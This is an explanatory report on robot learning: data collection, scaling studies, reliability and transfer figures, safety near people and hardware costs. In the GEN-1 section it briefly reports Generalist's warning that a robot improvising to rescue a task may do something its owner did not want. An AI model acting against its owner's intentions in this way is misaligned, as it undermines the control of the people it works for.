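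The collector can carry one of these devices into any kitchen, which makes it much easier to gather varied data than with a two-armed robot on a stand. The device measures its own movement, so nobody has to guess it from the images afterwards. But a person's arm moves the gripper, and people can reach and twist in ways that a given robot can't, so Xiaomi still added over 10,000 hours of data from actual robots. The demonstrations are also limited to what pincers can do.

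A sensor glove that Nair describes, made by Sunday Robotics, avoids the last problem by recording the wearer's movements as they happen. Sunday reports 99.1% success in homes that its robot had never seen. It also reports that the drop in performance from familiar homes to new ones fell from 82 percentage points to zero as the training data grew. These are the company's own figures, but Nair is right that few others publish this gap, which is a better indication of the value of data than the number of hours.

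### Video of people at work

Ordinary video is the cheapest source. YouTube alone holds about 35,000 years of it by Goldberg's count, and topicqueue describes a head-mounted camera rig with parts that cost less than $200. But the video doesn't contain the movements a robot should make or the forces involved. Software has to estimate hand positions from flat images, which Goldberg thinks is too imprecise for robot learning and will remain so for the foreseeable future.

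Nair also raises an objection that better software can't resolve. A policy has to choose between different ways of grasping a cup, but a video shows only what happened with the grasp the person used, not what would have happened an inch to the left.

*LAPT-Scale* (2026) tested the first problem directly by training a policy on increasing amounts of human video while keeping the robot data fixed, with 60 trials on a real robot at each stage. The only other variable was how the movements in the video were labelled. One version used estimates of hand motion, and the other used a code that a model learned for what changes from one image to the next.

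| Human video | Hand-motion labels | Learned labels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0% | 55.0% |
| 1,000 hours | 58.3% | 63.3% |
| 3,000 hours | 75.0% | 80.0% |
| 5,000 hours | 55.0% | 85.0% |

With hand-motion labels, the last 2,000 hours of human video eliminated the whole gain. Success on a task with cups fell from 100% to 40%, too large a drop to attribute to chance, even with only 20 trials. Someone who tested only those labels could have concluded that adding human video stops helping after 3,000 hours.

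Human video also seems to need robot data alongside it to be useful. *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) found that policies could learn from human video only after they had trained on enough different scenes, tasks and robots. Nair reports a similar result from EgoVerse, a dataset with 2,087 demonstrators in 240 scenes. Varied human video did not help by itself, but it did once the researchers added two hours of data in which people and robots did the same tasks in the same places. In Doriwala, Mannam and colleagues' *Can Robots Learn from Watching Us?* (2026), a limited number of human demonstrations nearly doubled a robot's performance in unfamiliar surroundings when robot data was scarce.

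### Simulation

A simulator can produce robot data as fast as the computing budget allows, with every position and force known exactly. Training on simulated data works well for drones and for walking robots, which have learned backflips this way. It also works for simple grasping. Goldberg's group generated 6 million example grasps from 10,000 digital objects, and the resulting system, Dex-Net, could pick almost anything out of a bin.

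Simulators are much less reliable once objects bend, slip or collide. Topicqueue describes a test called GAUGE, which compared three widely used simulators with measurements of real objects in 14 kinds of task. None of the simulators was accurate on all 14, and the largest errors came with sudden impacts, fast-moving cloth and soft solids, which are the situations where robots most need practice. Goldberg says an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water.

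He overstates the case when he says that simulation doesn't seem to work for dexterity. Li and colleagues had trained a controller in simulation to turn blocks inside a robot hand, although the blocks were rigid.

Simulation also covers only what its designers think to include. Visitors to Goldberg's laboratory dropped their car keys into the bin, and the robot picked them out every time. When his company took the system into real warehouses, many of the parcels were loose plastic bags, which his group had hardly tested. If the suction cup lands on a fold in the bag, the fold opens when the robot lifts it, and the bag falls.

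### Robots already at work

The company, Ambi Robotics, dealt with the bags by learning from data its own machines collected. It records every pick, including how long it took and whether the parcel fell. By late 2025 its machines had sorted 100 million packages and recorded 200,000 hours of data, or about 7 seconds per package, Goldberg says in *Igniting the Real Robot Revolution Requires Closing the “Data Gap”* (2025). The data costs almost nothing extra, because customers pay for the sorting. Ambi has used it to improve the sorting machines and to develop a new one that stacks boxes.

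Goldberg calls this a data flywheel and considers it the most practical way to close the gap. A robot has to work well enough for someone to buy it before it can collect data on the job, and he doubts that learning alone will get it that far. Ambi therefore combines trained models with conventional engineering, such as explicit motion planning and calculating the joint angles that put the gripper in the right place. The machines still drop a package a few times an hour, and people step in to help.

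Goldberg co-founded Ambi, so he has a commercial interest in the method he recommends. The method's weakness is that robots collect data only on the jobs they already do. Most industrial robots repeat one motion all day, and 200,000 hours of handling parcels teaches a robot very little about buttoning a shirt. A company can use data from sorting to help its robots learn a related task such as stacking, but nobody has yet sold enough household robots to begin this process in homes.

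### What GEN-0 and DYNA-2 measured

If robots improve predictably with more data, a company can calculate what to buy. Language-model developers have relied on such scaling laws for years. The usual form, which Generalist fits to its own results, is

L(D) = (D_c / D)^α,

where D is the amount of data, L is the model's error and D_c and α are constants. A larger α means that more data helps more. For a robot policy, the error is normally the difference between the movement that the model predicts and the movement in a recording. It isn't the rate at which a robot fails.

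Generalist trained versions of its GEN-0 model on different amounts of its 270,000 hours of data, then trained each version further on 16 sets of tasks. More initial data lowered the error on all 16. The smallest model, with one billion parameters, stopped improving early, while models with 6 and 7 billion continued to improve.

The company also ran blind tests on real robots. Robots trained on more initial data succeeded more often, even with only 5.6 hours of data for the tasks themselves. But the best results, up to 99% success in some cases, came from adding all of the task data, more than 550 hours. Generalist's report has a section headed "Robotics is No Longer Limited By Data", which seems to conflict with that finding. A factory with one valuable task could easily collect 550 hours of data, but nobody would collect that much for each task in a home, where the tasks keep changing.

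Dyna Robotics tested a much wider range. It trained its DYNA-2 model on 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 1 million hours of human video, with the same mix of sources each time and no robot data. A summary of the company's technical report on gmagazine gives the results. Dyna first compared the model's predictions with recordings of robots doing 39 tasks, and the error followed

L = 0.306 × D^−0.0713.

With this exponent, ten times as much video lowers the error by only 15%, and halving it would take about 17,000 times as much. Most of the actual improvement came between 10,000 and 100,000 hours, so the smooth formula is an approximation.

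Dyna then gave each version up to 10 hours of robot data per task and tested it on 14 tasks with real robots. The average score rose from 20% to 28%, 45% and then 53% as the amount of video increased. The score more than doubled while the prediction error fell by about a third. Performance on one task jumped suddenly, which could not have been foreseen from the steady fall in prediction error. No version with up to 100,000 hours of video ever turned the key in a lockbox, but the version with a million hours did it 90% of the time.

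Dyna publicizes a more dramatic result, that success on precise manufacturing tasks rose from 20% to between 80% and 90%, but topicqueue traces that figure to a single task. The million-hour version was best on 9 of the 14 tasks, so on the other five the extra video didn't help or made performance worse. Dyna chose, ran and scored the tests, and it has released neither the model nor the data. Outsiders could repeat part of the first test, since 27 of its 39 tasks come from a public dataset.

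Dyna reports that DYNA-2 met the quality standard 87% of the time at a site it had never seen, compared with 46% for its predecessor. This is the company's most useful figure for a customer. On Dyna's own premises, both models pass nearly 100% of the time. Dyna says it matched the two models' training data for the comparison, so the gain probably comes from the new design, and the comparison can't measure what the million hours contributed.

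### Other scaling studies

Several other groups have varied the amount of data and counted successes on real robots. *GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* (2026), one of the better-controlled studies, increased human video from zero to 7,831 hours in four increments while holding the robot data and the number of training steps constant. Success on four tasks rose with each increase.

*ZimaBlue* (2026), from a research group at the Chinese retailer JD, tested a robot on tasks that were absent from the training data. With 300 hours of data from the robot itself, it succeeded 36.1% of the time. Success rose to 46.1% with data from other robots, to 66.9% with 60,000 hours of video, and to 77.8% with 120,000 hours. The last doubling removed about a third of the remaining failures. Two data points can't establish a trend, but if every further doubling did the same, 99% success would take about 26 million hours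 of video. That is about 3% of Goldberg's 876 million hours, and it would cost about $500 million at $20 an hour.

Some tasks didn't improve with more data. *GE-Act 2.0* (2026) increased its training set from 300 to 30,000 hours, and nearly all of its 20 groups of skills improved on both of its robots. But the robots never closed a zip in 240 trials across all the training set sizes. The cause could be the grippers, missing touch data or too few examples of zips. More recording would fix only the last of these.

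Given these results, prediction error is probably a useful guide to performance on average. *EgoScale* (2026), an NVIDIA study with up to 20,000 hours of human video, found that the error strongly predicted how well its robot hand performed. But error is a poor guide to any single task, as the lockbox showed. Some studies measure little besides prediction error. *IronMind* (2026) reports a smooth scaling law from 250 to 10,000 hours of data, but mostly for movements planned without feedback, which covered at most 45% of the distance to the object.

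### The *Science Robotics* debate

In May 2025, six roboticists debated in Atlanta whether data will solve robotics, with Goldberg as moderator. *Science Robotics* published their arguments that August as Amato, Hutchinson and colleagues' *Data will solve robotics and automation* (2025). The organisers assigned the sides, and Grassmann (2025) notes in *Will Data Solve Robotics?* that all six privately favour some mixture of learning and engineering.

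Daniela Rus and Russ Tedrake of MIT and Animesh Garg of Georgia Tech argued for learning from data. According to MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics*, Rus said that physics equations work in controlled settings but fail outside them. Nobody can write down a model of a pile of laundry. Tedrake described a robot that learned to core and slice apples. As his group added demonstrations of other tasks, the robot began to recover from its mistakes in ways that engineers used to program by hand. Garg argued that robotics has split into communities with incompatible methods, and that learning from data gives them a common foundation.

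Aude Billard of EPFL in Switzerland replied that data is necessary but "insufficient on its own", and that collecting more of the same is a waste because only new information helps. Leslie Kaelbling of MIT warned of systems that work "until they suddenly don't", and saw the real question as how much knowledge to build in and how much to learn. Frank Park of Seoul National University objected to the cost, and added that a robot that handles more than 99 percent of cases can still do serious harm in the rest. An audience member pointed out that simulated data comes from a model, so the data side was already relying on the other side's work.

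Experiments since then have strengthened the case for data. By late 2026 several groups had shown that human video produced large gains on real robots, which an opponent could reasonably have doubted in 2025. Billard's point has also held up. The clothes-folding robot gained nothing from its last 40 hours of demonstrations because they contained nothing new, and DYNA-2 still averaged only 53% after training on a million hours of video.

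Park's objection is the hardest to answer by recording more data, because rare failures seldom appear in it. The answer depends on where the robot works. In a warehouse, a conventional safety system can stop the arm and a person can pick up the parcel. Goldberg's mixture suits that setting well, and Ambi's 100 million packages are better evidence for it than anything said on stage. A household robot faces far more kinds of rare events, and usually nobody is on duty to deal with them.

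## Reliability and transfer to new settings

Reliability is how often a robot completes its task to the required standard, over a long period, without intervention. Transfer is success on objects, places or tasks the robot didn't train on. A robot can have one without the other. For example, a welding arm in a car factory almost never misses, but welding is all it can do. π0.7 can attempt tasks it wasn't trained on, but it fails in 20% to 40% of attempts.

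A video of a robot folding a shirt doesn't show whether the robot is reliable or whether it can work in new settings. A robot that fails half the time needs two attempts, on average, to record a success, and viewers can't tell whether it was trained on the same shirt and table.

### How small failure rates add up

Suppose a task has n steps, each step succeeds with probability p, and one failed step ruins the task. If failures are independent, the whole task succeeds with probability pⁿ. Clearing up after dinner could easily take 20 steps. At 95% per step, the robot finishes the job

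0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%

of the time, and at 99% per step it finishes 82% of the time. To finish 95% of the time, it would need 99.7% per step. As in the table-clearing example, retrying failed steps would raise these figures.

At 500 picks an hour, a warehouse robot that is 99% reliable fails five times an hour, and one that is 99.9% reliable fails once every two hours. A person has to deal with many of those failures, so the extra 0.9 percentage points can determine whether the robot saves any labor.

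High reliability also takes a long time to prove. If a robot succeeds n times in a row, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Twenty perfect trials, as many as most papers on robot policies run, can't rule out a failure rate of about 15%. Proving 99.9% reliability takes about 3,000 successes in a row, and the result holds only for the conditions tested.

### Fourteen tasks and five grades

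In their February 2026 survey, Rivière and Denain graded 14 tasks by how close robots were to doing them as paid work. They based each grade on the robot that did the task best, so the grades don't describe any single robot.

| Grade | What robots have shown | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Early research stage | Only fragments of the task | Cooking simple meals, assembling IKEA furniture |
| Significant limits in lab | Individual skills, under severe constraints | Connecting cables inside a PC, inserting small objects, watering plants, cleaning a kitchen, taking out the rubbish |
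| Validated in lab | Most of the task, in controlled conditions, with reasonable reliability | Sorting packages on a conveyor, folding laundry, tidying a bedroom |
| Pilot deployment | Real work in a limited area or role | Carrying a person through a building, delivering food |
| Production deployment | Commercial work with proven economic value | Picking and placing mixed items, navigating underwater |

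Robots perform all three navigation tasks outside the lab, but only one of the 11 tasks that involve handling objects. Rivière and Denain attribute this gap to navigation being more forgiving, since small position errors rarely matter, the robot doesn't have to control contact forces, and skills learned in simulation work more reliably in the real world. The underwater robot Hydrus inspects pipes and cables at depths of up to 300 metres, and mining companies run thousands of self-driving trucks.

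Companies that make navigation robots have mostly avoided the transfer problem by limiting where the robots operate. Delivery robots work only in small zones of a few cities, and the self-driving wheelchairs at Tokyo's Narita Airport may follow set routes. Delivery robots still get stuck in the middle of the road occasionally. In Amazon's warehouses, a broken-down robot can force staff to close a much larger area around it so that they can reach it safely, according to BTW Media's *Amazon Robotics at one million machines*.

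### Warehouse picking

The only handling task with the top grade is picking mixed items in a warehouse. One of Rivière and Denain's two examples of this is Vulcan, a pair of Amazon robots that put items into crowded fabric shelves and take them out again. Based on interviews with roboticists, they put the reliability of such warehouse work at over 99%, but Amazon's published results for Vulcan are much lower.

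*Stow* (2025) covers the robot that fills the shelves, which can push items aside with a thin metal plank to make room. Amazon's staff checked the outcomes of 100,000 attempts in a working warehouse:

| Outcome | Share of attempts |
|---|---|
| Item stored correctly | 85.86% |
| Item not stored, but still safely in the gripper | 9.31% |
| Item dropped | 3.77% |
| Item damaged | 0.24% |
| Other defect, such as an item sticking out | 0.82% |

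The robot stored 224 items an hour, compared with 243 for people on the same floor. At that pace, the defects in the last three rows add up to about a dozen an hour. The robot succeeded 91% of the time when the bin already had room and 67% of the time when it had to push things aside.

The robot that takes items out can refuse a request, which makes its reliability harder to state. *Vulcan Pick*, by Park, Kulick and colleagues, describes a trial in which it succeeded in 90.9% of its attempts. But BTW Media points out that it completed only 4,690 of the 6,561 requests it received in the first three months of 2025, or 71.5%. Many of the others went to a person because the robot found no safe way to grasp the item. Refusing is sensible, because a refusal costs less than a broken bottle, but a company that expects the robot to do 90.9% of the work will need more staff than it planned for. Amazon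 is fairly open about this, and says in *Introducing Vulcan* that Vulcan can handle about three quarters of the company's products.

The roboticists behind the 99% figure may have counted an item as a success if the robot got it on a later try, or had simpler jobs in mind. The second robot that Rivière and Denain cite, Boston Dynamics' Stretch, unloads cardboard boxes from containers and is fully on sale. Leonida (2025) reports in *Amazon's Vulcan Robot is Set to Revolutionize Order Fulfillment* that Vulcan was still in a beta test in mid-2025, when Amazon expanded it from six robots to 30 at one site. Stretch is therefore stronger evidence for the top grade.

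A warehouse can use a robot that fails this often because many of the failures do little harm. *Demonstrating Multi-Suction Item Picking at Scale via Multi-Modal Learning of Pick* (2025), another Amazon study, separates failures by their consequences. If the item stays in its container, the robot can try again. If it falls on the floor, a person may have to fetch it before it gets in another robot's way. Picking up two items at once causes errors later in the process, and Amazon has to replace a damaged item. By Amazon's estimate, a better method of choosing picks could reduce wrong picks by 38% and dropped items by 41%, but double picks by only 2%, differences that a single success rate would not show.

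Amazon's parcel-sorting robots, called Robin, handle up to 5 million packages a day, according to *Demonstrating Large-Scale Package Manipulation via Learned Metrics of Pick Success* (2023). BTW Media gives their success rate as 98%. That would mean up to 100,000 failed picks a day if each package took one attempt. Amazon can tolerate these failures because a robot can often try again, or the parcel can go another way.

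### Towels, bedrooms and kitchens

Folding towels is the household chore that has come closest to warehouse work. DYNA-1, a model from Dyna Robotics, folded napkins with a pair of fixed arms for 24 hours, and the company reports that nobody had to step in. Rivière and Denain say it folded more than 850 napkins, while Allinson (2025), in *Dyna Robotics unveils ‘breakthrough in robust, real-world embodied AI’*, says more than 700. The success rate was 99.4%, or about five bad napkins in the day, and the robot worked at roughly 60% of a person's speed.

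Dyna's robots then folded over 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, and 99% passed the quality check. This is much better evidence than the napkin run, because paying customers supplied the towels. But hotel towels are very similar, so folding them requires little transfer.

Physical Intelligence's robots fold some of a family's laundry more reliably than the rest. They fold T-shirts and shorts correctly 95% of the time but jeans only 75%, and someone has to button any shirts first. They have folded 50 unfamiliar items in an unfamiliar home, which is why Rivière and Denain grade laundry as validated in the lab.

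Bedroom tidying gets the same grade, but robots do it less reliably. The company trained π0.5 on data from about 104 homes. In new homes, π0.5 put clothes in baskets and made beds almost as well as a model trained in those homes. The robot often needs more than one try, but trying again to pick up a sock only takes more time.

Kitchen cleaning is a grade lower because no robot has done the whole job. Rivière and Denain define it as loading the dishwasher, putting clean things away and wiping the surfaces. Figure's robot can load plates and glasses, add detergent and start the wash, but it doesn't handle forks and knives. Physical Intelligence's robots have wiped counters and put items in drawers, partly in homes that were not in the training data. Conditions that change every evening in the same kitchen may be harder for these robots than a new kitchen. Nobody had tested how the robots cope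 with a nearly full dishwasher or with food that has dried onto the plate.

### What long runs show

An uncut hour of video is more informative than a short clip because it includes the mistakes. In Figure's hour-long video of parcel sorting, the humanoid turned packages so that a scanner could read them, moved boxes quickly and flattened plastic bags more gently. It sometimes struggled but recovered without a long stoppage. At the claimed accuracy of 95%, someone else would still have to deal with many parcels over a full shift. Figure didn't show the robot handling other types or sizes of package, so the video provides little evidence about transfer.

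The highest reliability figures for varied, dexterous work come from Generalist's *GEN-1*, the company's April 2026 announcement. It reports an average success rate of 99%, compared with 64% for its previous model and 19% for a version with no pretraining, meaning no broad training before it learned the task. The averages of 64% and 19% match the three tasks for which the announcement gives separate results:

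| Task | No pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing a robot vacuum | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |

Generalist doesn't give the number of trials behind these percentages, but it does show long runs. GEN-1 folded T-shirts 86 times in a row, serviced vacuums more than 200 times and packed blocks more than 1,800 times. By the 3/n rule, the T-shirt run can't rule out a failure rate of 3.5%. A robot that is 99% reliable would complete 200 vacuum repetitions in a row only about 13% of the time, so either GEN-1 is better than 99% at this task or Generalist showed one of its luckier runs. Luck can't explain the block-packing run, because a robot that is 99% reliable has only about a one in 70 million chance of 1,800 successes in a row.

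The claim of very high reliability on simple, repeated tasks is believable. Generalist says that not every task it tried reached 99%, and that some jobs would need even higher reliability or speed. It also gave GEN-1 about an hour of robot data for each task, so the results show that the model learns quickly but don't show that it can do a new job without training.

There is some evidence of transfer within a task. When someone bumped a washer out of position, GEN-1 would put it down and grasp it again, push it partly into a slot for support, or use its other hand. Generalist describes these recoveries as well outside the training data. It also warns that a robot that improvises to rescue a task may do something its owner didn't want.

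### Why transfer is the main bottleneck

Rivière and Denain call transfer the main bottleneck because most impressive demonstrations come from robots trained for the specific task and setting shown. A robot that can open only one lock with one key has few uses. In a factory, such a robot would compete with a purpose-built machine that does the same job faster and more reliably.

Dyna Robotics' results show how much a robot's performance can drop at a new site. DYNA-1 folded napkins for a day with 99.4% success, but met the quality standard only 46% of the time at an unfamiliar site. Success rates also depend on how success is defined. Dyna reports that in a wider set of real-world tests, DYNA-1 and its successor both completed the task 99.9% of the time, but the successor's work met customers' standards 1.55 times as often. Even if all of the successor's work met those standards, more than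 a third of DYNA-1's completed tasks did not.

*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (Toyota Research Institute LBM Team, 2025) tests whether broad training helps. The team trained a policy on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations, including its own demonstrations of more than 500 tasks. It then trained the policy further on each test task and compared it with policies trained only on that task. The team ran 1,800 real-world trials, usually 50 per policy on each task, and the people running the robots didn't know which policy was in control.

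In normal conditions, the pretrained policy was clearly better on 3 of 16 familiar tasks in simulation. When conditions differed from those in the training data, it was clearly better on 10 of the 16. Most of the benefit of broad training therefore appeared under changed conditions, which a robot outside the lab needs to handle. Pretraining also reduced the number of demonstrations needed to teach new tasks. With 15% of the demonstrations for setting a breakfast table, the pretrained policy got further through the task than a single-task policy trained on all of them.

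But pretraining didn't remove the need for training on the task itself. Without that training, the pretrained policy did no better than the single-task policies on any of the real tasks, and sometimes did worse. The study also can't show how close such policies are to commercial use, because the team deliberately made the tasks hard, aiming for a success rate of about 50%. Pretrained policies can also fail in odd ways, even after further training. In 89 of 200 simulated attempts at turning a cup upside down, the further-trained policy never moved from its starting position.

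*World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026) reports that VLAs are good at applying what they know to new words and objects, but struggle with unfamiliar movements in new places. Its policy, DreamZero, builds on a model trained to generate video and predicts both how the scene will change and how the robot should move. In real-robot tests, it did more than twice as well as leading VLAs on new tasks and in new surroundings. VLAs can recognise an unfamiliar drawer more easily than they can work out how to pull it, which fits the earlier evidence that language is no longer the weak part.

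### Training at each customer's site

In October 2026, Physical Intelligence took a different approach and let other companies adapt its models themselves. *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) announces a service that lets a company upload demonstrations, train a model on them and run it on its own robots over the internet. That company then tests the robot, collects more data on whatever went wrong, and repeats the process.

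The early partners do a wide range of work. A company called Actor used one of the models to drive a wheel loader with nobody in the cab on a paying job in Utah, where it loaded material into a truck. Another, Almond, spent four days training its two-armed robot to smooth the edges of parts for its own assembly. Physical Intelligence says some partners had network problems, a kind of failure that a robot running the model on its own computer wouldn't have.

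The announcement gives no success rates, so we can't tell from it how reliable any of these robots are. It does show that one family of models can adapt to very different machines, though each partner had to supply its own data. Four days of training is acceptable for a factory that runs one job for a year, but a household can't spend four days retraining its robot each time it buys a new pan.

### Record-breaking runners and factory shifts

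In August 2026, the humanoid robot Tiangong ran 100 metres in 8.86 seconds at a competition in Beijing, beating Usain Bolt's world record of 9.58. The same month, Wang Xingxing, founder of the leading humanoid maker Unitree, said that his company's robots in car factories were limited to simple assembly and were less efficient than people. They also needed retraining for each new task. Gasgoo's *With Bolt's Record Broken, Why Are Humanoid Robots Still Struggling to Enter* (2026) reports both the race and Wang's remarks. It also reports that, of more than 22,000 humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026, about a third went into entertainment, but only 12.8% into manufacturing and 4.9% into warehouses.

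The two results are compatible because a sprint tests little of what a factory needs. It is nine seconds of navigation on a flat track with nothing to pick up. A factory robot has to handle parts for a whole shift, and its motors may not last that long. Forberg (2026), in *The industrial keynotes were the substance*, describes what manufacturers told a conference in Stuttgart that September. Forberg's company sells robot training data, so he has a financial reason to emphasize problems that more data would solve, but many of the problems he reports are mechanical.

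At Arcelik-LG, which makes air conditioners, a humanoid moved a rubber part onto cardboard every 12 seconds with 85% success. At that rate, it would fail 45 times an hour. Nobody had to step in, but the longest run lasted only 30 minutes before the robot overheated. Renault and its partner Wandercraft had similar trouble. Their robots' motors overheated after two to three hours of heavy lifting, and the fingered hands they tried on metal parts broke within days. Siemens wants robots to run for 95% of their scheduled time. Most prototypes run for two to four hours, but a factory shift lasts eight to twelve.

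Teaching is also slow. Renault and Wandercraft need about six months to teach a humanoid one factory operation, and car makers want it done in days or weeks. Joachim Fetzer of FMC3 Robotics pointed out that tools wear and processes change, so the data from a pilot gradually stops matching the production line. Even a robot that stays at one station therefore needs some ability to transfer what it learned to changed conditions.

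### Safety near people

Robots that work near people can injure them, and such failures must be much rarer than other kinds. Scientific American's *Why Humanoid Robots Still Can't Survive in the Real World* quotes Rodney Brooks's 2025 advice to stay at least 3 metres away from a full-size walking robot because it may fall. A fixed arm can cut its power and stop, but a walking robot needs power to stay upright, so switching it off can make it fall and hurt someone. A robot twice as tall with the same proportions weighs eight times as much and falls twice as far, so it lands with 16 times the energy. Harmless falls by small humanoids on stage are therefore little evidence that larger ones are safe.

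Several speakers in Stuttgart recommended wheels instead of legs, which would remove most of the risk of falling. But a robot on wheels can still hit someone with its arm. Fraunhofer IPA, a German research institute, measured the collision forces of humanoids and similar robots from four manufacturers and compared them with international safety limits. Almost every result was in the yellow to red range. European rules do not allow one of the robots, Unitree's G1, to operate in the mode that lets a robot share space with people by limiting its force.

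Siemens requires its suppliers to be certified under ISO 10218, the main international safety standard for industrial robots. But André Scholz of Siemens said that a humanoid working without a fence would need safeguards that don't yet exist in certified form, such as the ability to predict what a person is about to do. For now, Renault's robot freezes whenever a laser scanner detects someone inside a set perimeter, which protects people but interrupts the robot's work each time a worker walks past.

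Engineers from Porsche want to apply a method from self-driving cars to robots. A robot's developer would list the possible hazards, set measurable safety requirements, test the robot against them and then collect evidence from hours of real work. By the 3/n rule, showing that a robot causes fewer than one serious injury per 100,000 hours requires about 300,000 hours without such an injury. A hundred robots working 16 hours a day would take about six months to accumulate those hours.

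The Porsche engineers also argue that every new task or environment needs its own safety case. A factory can prepare one for a single station and keep people away from the robot until the case is ready. A household robot would need a safety case that covers kitchens its maker has never seen, including ones with children and pets. Few kitchens are large enough for people to stay 3 metres away from the robot.

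## Hardware cost and the supply of parts

A robot that is reliable enough for a job may still cost more than the person who does it now. Its purchase price is a poor guide to what it costs to use. A $5,000 robot that breaks within a month can cost more than a $50,000 one that lasts for years, and a robot that works at a quarter of a person's speed needs four hours to do what the person does in one.

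### From price to cost per human-equivalent hour

The cost per operating hour spreads the purchase price over the hours the robot lasts, then adds upkeep and supervision. The cost per human-equivalent hour also takes account of how much the robot gets done, since a human-equivalent hour is the amount of work one person does in an hour:

cost per human-equivalent hour = (price ÷ service hours + upkeep per hour + supervision per hour) ÷ (relative speed × success rate)

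Suppose a robot costs $20,000 and lasts 10,000 hours. Upkeep costs $1 an hour and supervision $3, which is each robot's share if one person on $30 an hour looks after ten of them. The robot then costs $2 + $1 + $3 = $6 per operating hour. If it works at a quarter of human speed and succeeds 95% of the time, like Figure's humanoid in the parcel video, an hour's worth of human work costs

$6 ÷ (0.25 × 0.95) ≈ $25.

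The table shows what happens when one or two of these assumptions change.

| Assumptions | Per operating hour | Per human-equivalent hour |
|---|---|---|
| $20,000 robot, as above | $6.00 | $25 |
| Price falls to $5,000 | $4.50 | $19 |
| Robot is free | $4.00 | $17 |
| Speed doubles | $6.00 | $13 |
| No supervision | $3.00 | $13 |
| Price rises to $130,000 | $17.00 | $72 |
| $130,000 robot, speed doubles | $17.00 | $36 |

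Price is a main limit on expensive robots, but it matters less than speed and supervision for cheap ones. Cutting the price of the $20,000 robot by three quarters saves only half as much as either doubling its speed or removing the supervisor. For the $130,000 robot, the price accounts for $13 of the $17 cost per operating hour. Getting it for free would cut the cost from $72 to $17, and bringing it up to human speed would cut it to $18, but removing all supervision would only cut it to $59.

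Doubling the speed may save less than the table suggests. A robot that needs help once every hundred tasks will need it twice as often when it works twice as fast. Supervision would then rise to $6 an hour, and the cost would fall only to $19. The formula also counts a failure only as lost time, which is fair for a badly folded towel but leaves out the cost of a broken bottle.

### Prices in late 2026

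Unitree lists its small R1 AIR humanoid at $4,900, the standard R1 at $5,900, and the somewhat larger G1 from $13,500. Its full-size H2 starts at $29,900, according to eWeek's *Unitree H2*. These prices exclude tax and shipping.

NEO, a household humanoid from 1X, costs $20,000 or $499 a month, according to Mielnik (2026), *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*. The load and battery figures for NEO below are 1X's own, as reported in Mchunu (2026), *1X NEO Review (2026)*. The H2 figures come from a reseller's page, RobotShop's *Unitree H2 Humanoid Robot*.

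| Robot | Price | Battery life | Load per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unitree R1 AIR | $4,900 | About 1 hour | About 2 kg |
| Unitree R1 | $5,900 | About 1 hour | About 2 kg |
| Unitree G1 | $13,500 | About 2 hours | About 2 kg |
| 1X NEO | $20,000 | About 4 hours | About 8 kg |
| Unitree H2 | $29,900 | About 3 hours | About 7 kg |

In their survey, Rivière and Denain put Figure's humanoid at $130,000 and estimate that Stretch, Boston Dynamics' box-unloading robot, costs $300,000 to $500,000. Neither figure comes from the manufacturers.

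At these prices, the R1 AIR, R1 and G1 have no hands and their owners can't program them, so the robots can't do most of the work the formula covers, at any speed. Unitree strongly advises individual buyers to understand the limits of humanoids before buying one.

A version that can do useful research or work costs much more. MIT received a quote of $60,000 for a programmable G1 with three-fingered hands, more than four times the base price. The hands can explain only a small part of the difference, because *Humanoid Robot Price Break* reports that Unitree was offering a G1 with such hands for $16,000 in early 2025. Robots Asia's *Unitree H2 Humanoid Robot (Coming Soon)* lists the H2 at $40,900 outside China and $68,900 for the programmable version. At $60,000, the robot in the example would cost $42 per human-equivalent hour.

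Unitree's sales also suggest that most buyers pay well above the lowest price. Its 2025 sales came to 5,215 humanoids, and buyers paid roughly $24,000 (166,400 yuan) for each on average, according to prospectus figures in Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *China's humanoid robot makers explained* (2026).

NEO comes with hands, but it can't yet work fully on its own. Mielnik reports that remote operators will control it at first when it reaches American homes in late 2026. If every robot needed its own operator at $20 an hour, the cost per human-equivalent hour would be $97, and 25 hours of help would use up the monthly fee. 1X may accept this loss for a while, because the operators' work also teaches the robot new tasks.

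An expensive robot can still be cheap for the work it does. Suppose a Stretch costs $400,000 and runs 16 hours a day, 300 days a year, for six years. Its price comes to about $14 an hour. Rivière and Denain think it unloads boxes faster than people. Even at human speed, with 99% success and the same upkeep and supervision as before, the work a person does in an hour would cost $18. With upkeep of $5 an hour, it would cost $22, still less than with the $20,000 humanoid.

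### Service life, batteries and repairs

There is little evidence that a humanoid can last 10,000 hours, which is five years of work at one shift a day. Unitree gives no service life in hours for the R1 or G1. Its warranties run from 6 months for the R1 AIR to 18 months for the programmable G1, and six months at that rate is only about 1,000 hours.

A robot may well outlast its warranty, but its hourly cost depends heavily on how long it lasts. A $4,900 robot that lasted only 1,000 hours would cost $37 per human-equivalent hour, compared with $25 for the $20,000 robot if it lasted 10,000 hours. If the $20,000 robot lasted only 2,000 hours, that figure would rise to $59. Extending its life from 10,000 to 30,000 hours would save much less, lowering the cost from $25 to $20, because upkeep and supervision would make up most of the remaining cost.

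A household robot may become outdated before it wears out. A $20,000 robot used two hours a day for five years would work 3,650 hours and cost $40 per human-equivalent hour. A warehouse can run the same robot for two or three shifts a day, spreading the price over far more work.

Hands may wear out long before the rest of the robot, as they did in Renault and Wandercraft's trials. Elon Musk told Tesla's shareholders in December 2026 that robots cannot repair themselves (박, 2026, *테슬라 로봇 손, 시계 조립하고 산딸기도 살며시*). The research firm TrendForce forecasts that hands will make up 20% to 30% of a humanoid's hardware cost in the long run, according to the same article.

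At that share of the price, the hands on a $20,000 robot would cost $4,000 to $6,000. If they needed replacing every 1,000 hours, the owner would buy nine more sets over the robot's life. The replacements would add $15 to $23 to each human-equivalent hour, nearly doubling the cost at the upper end. A factory or warehouse can often avoid this expense by using a simple gripper.

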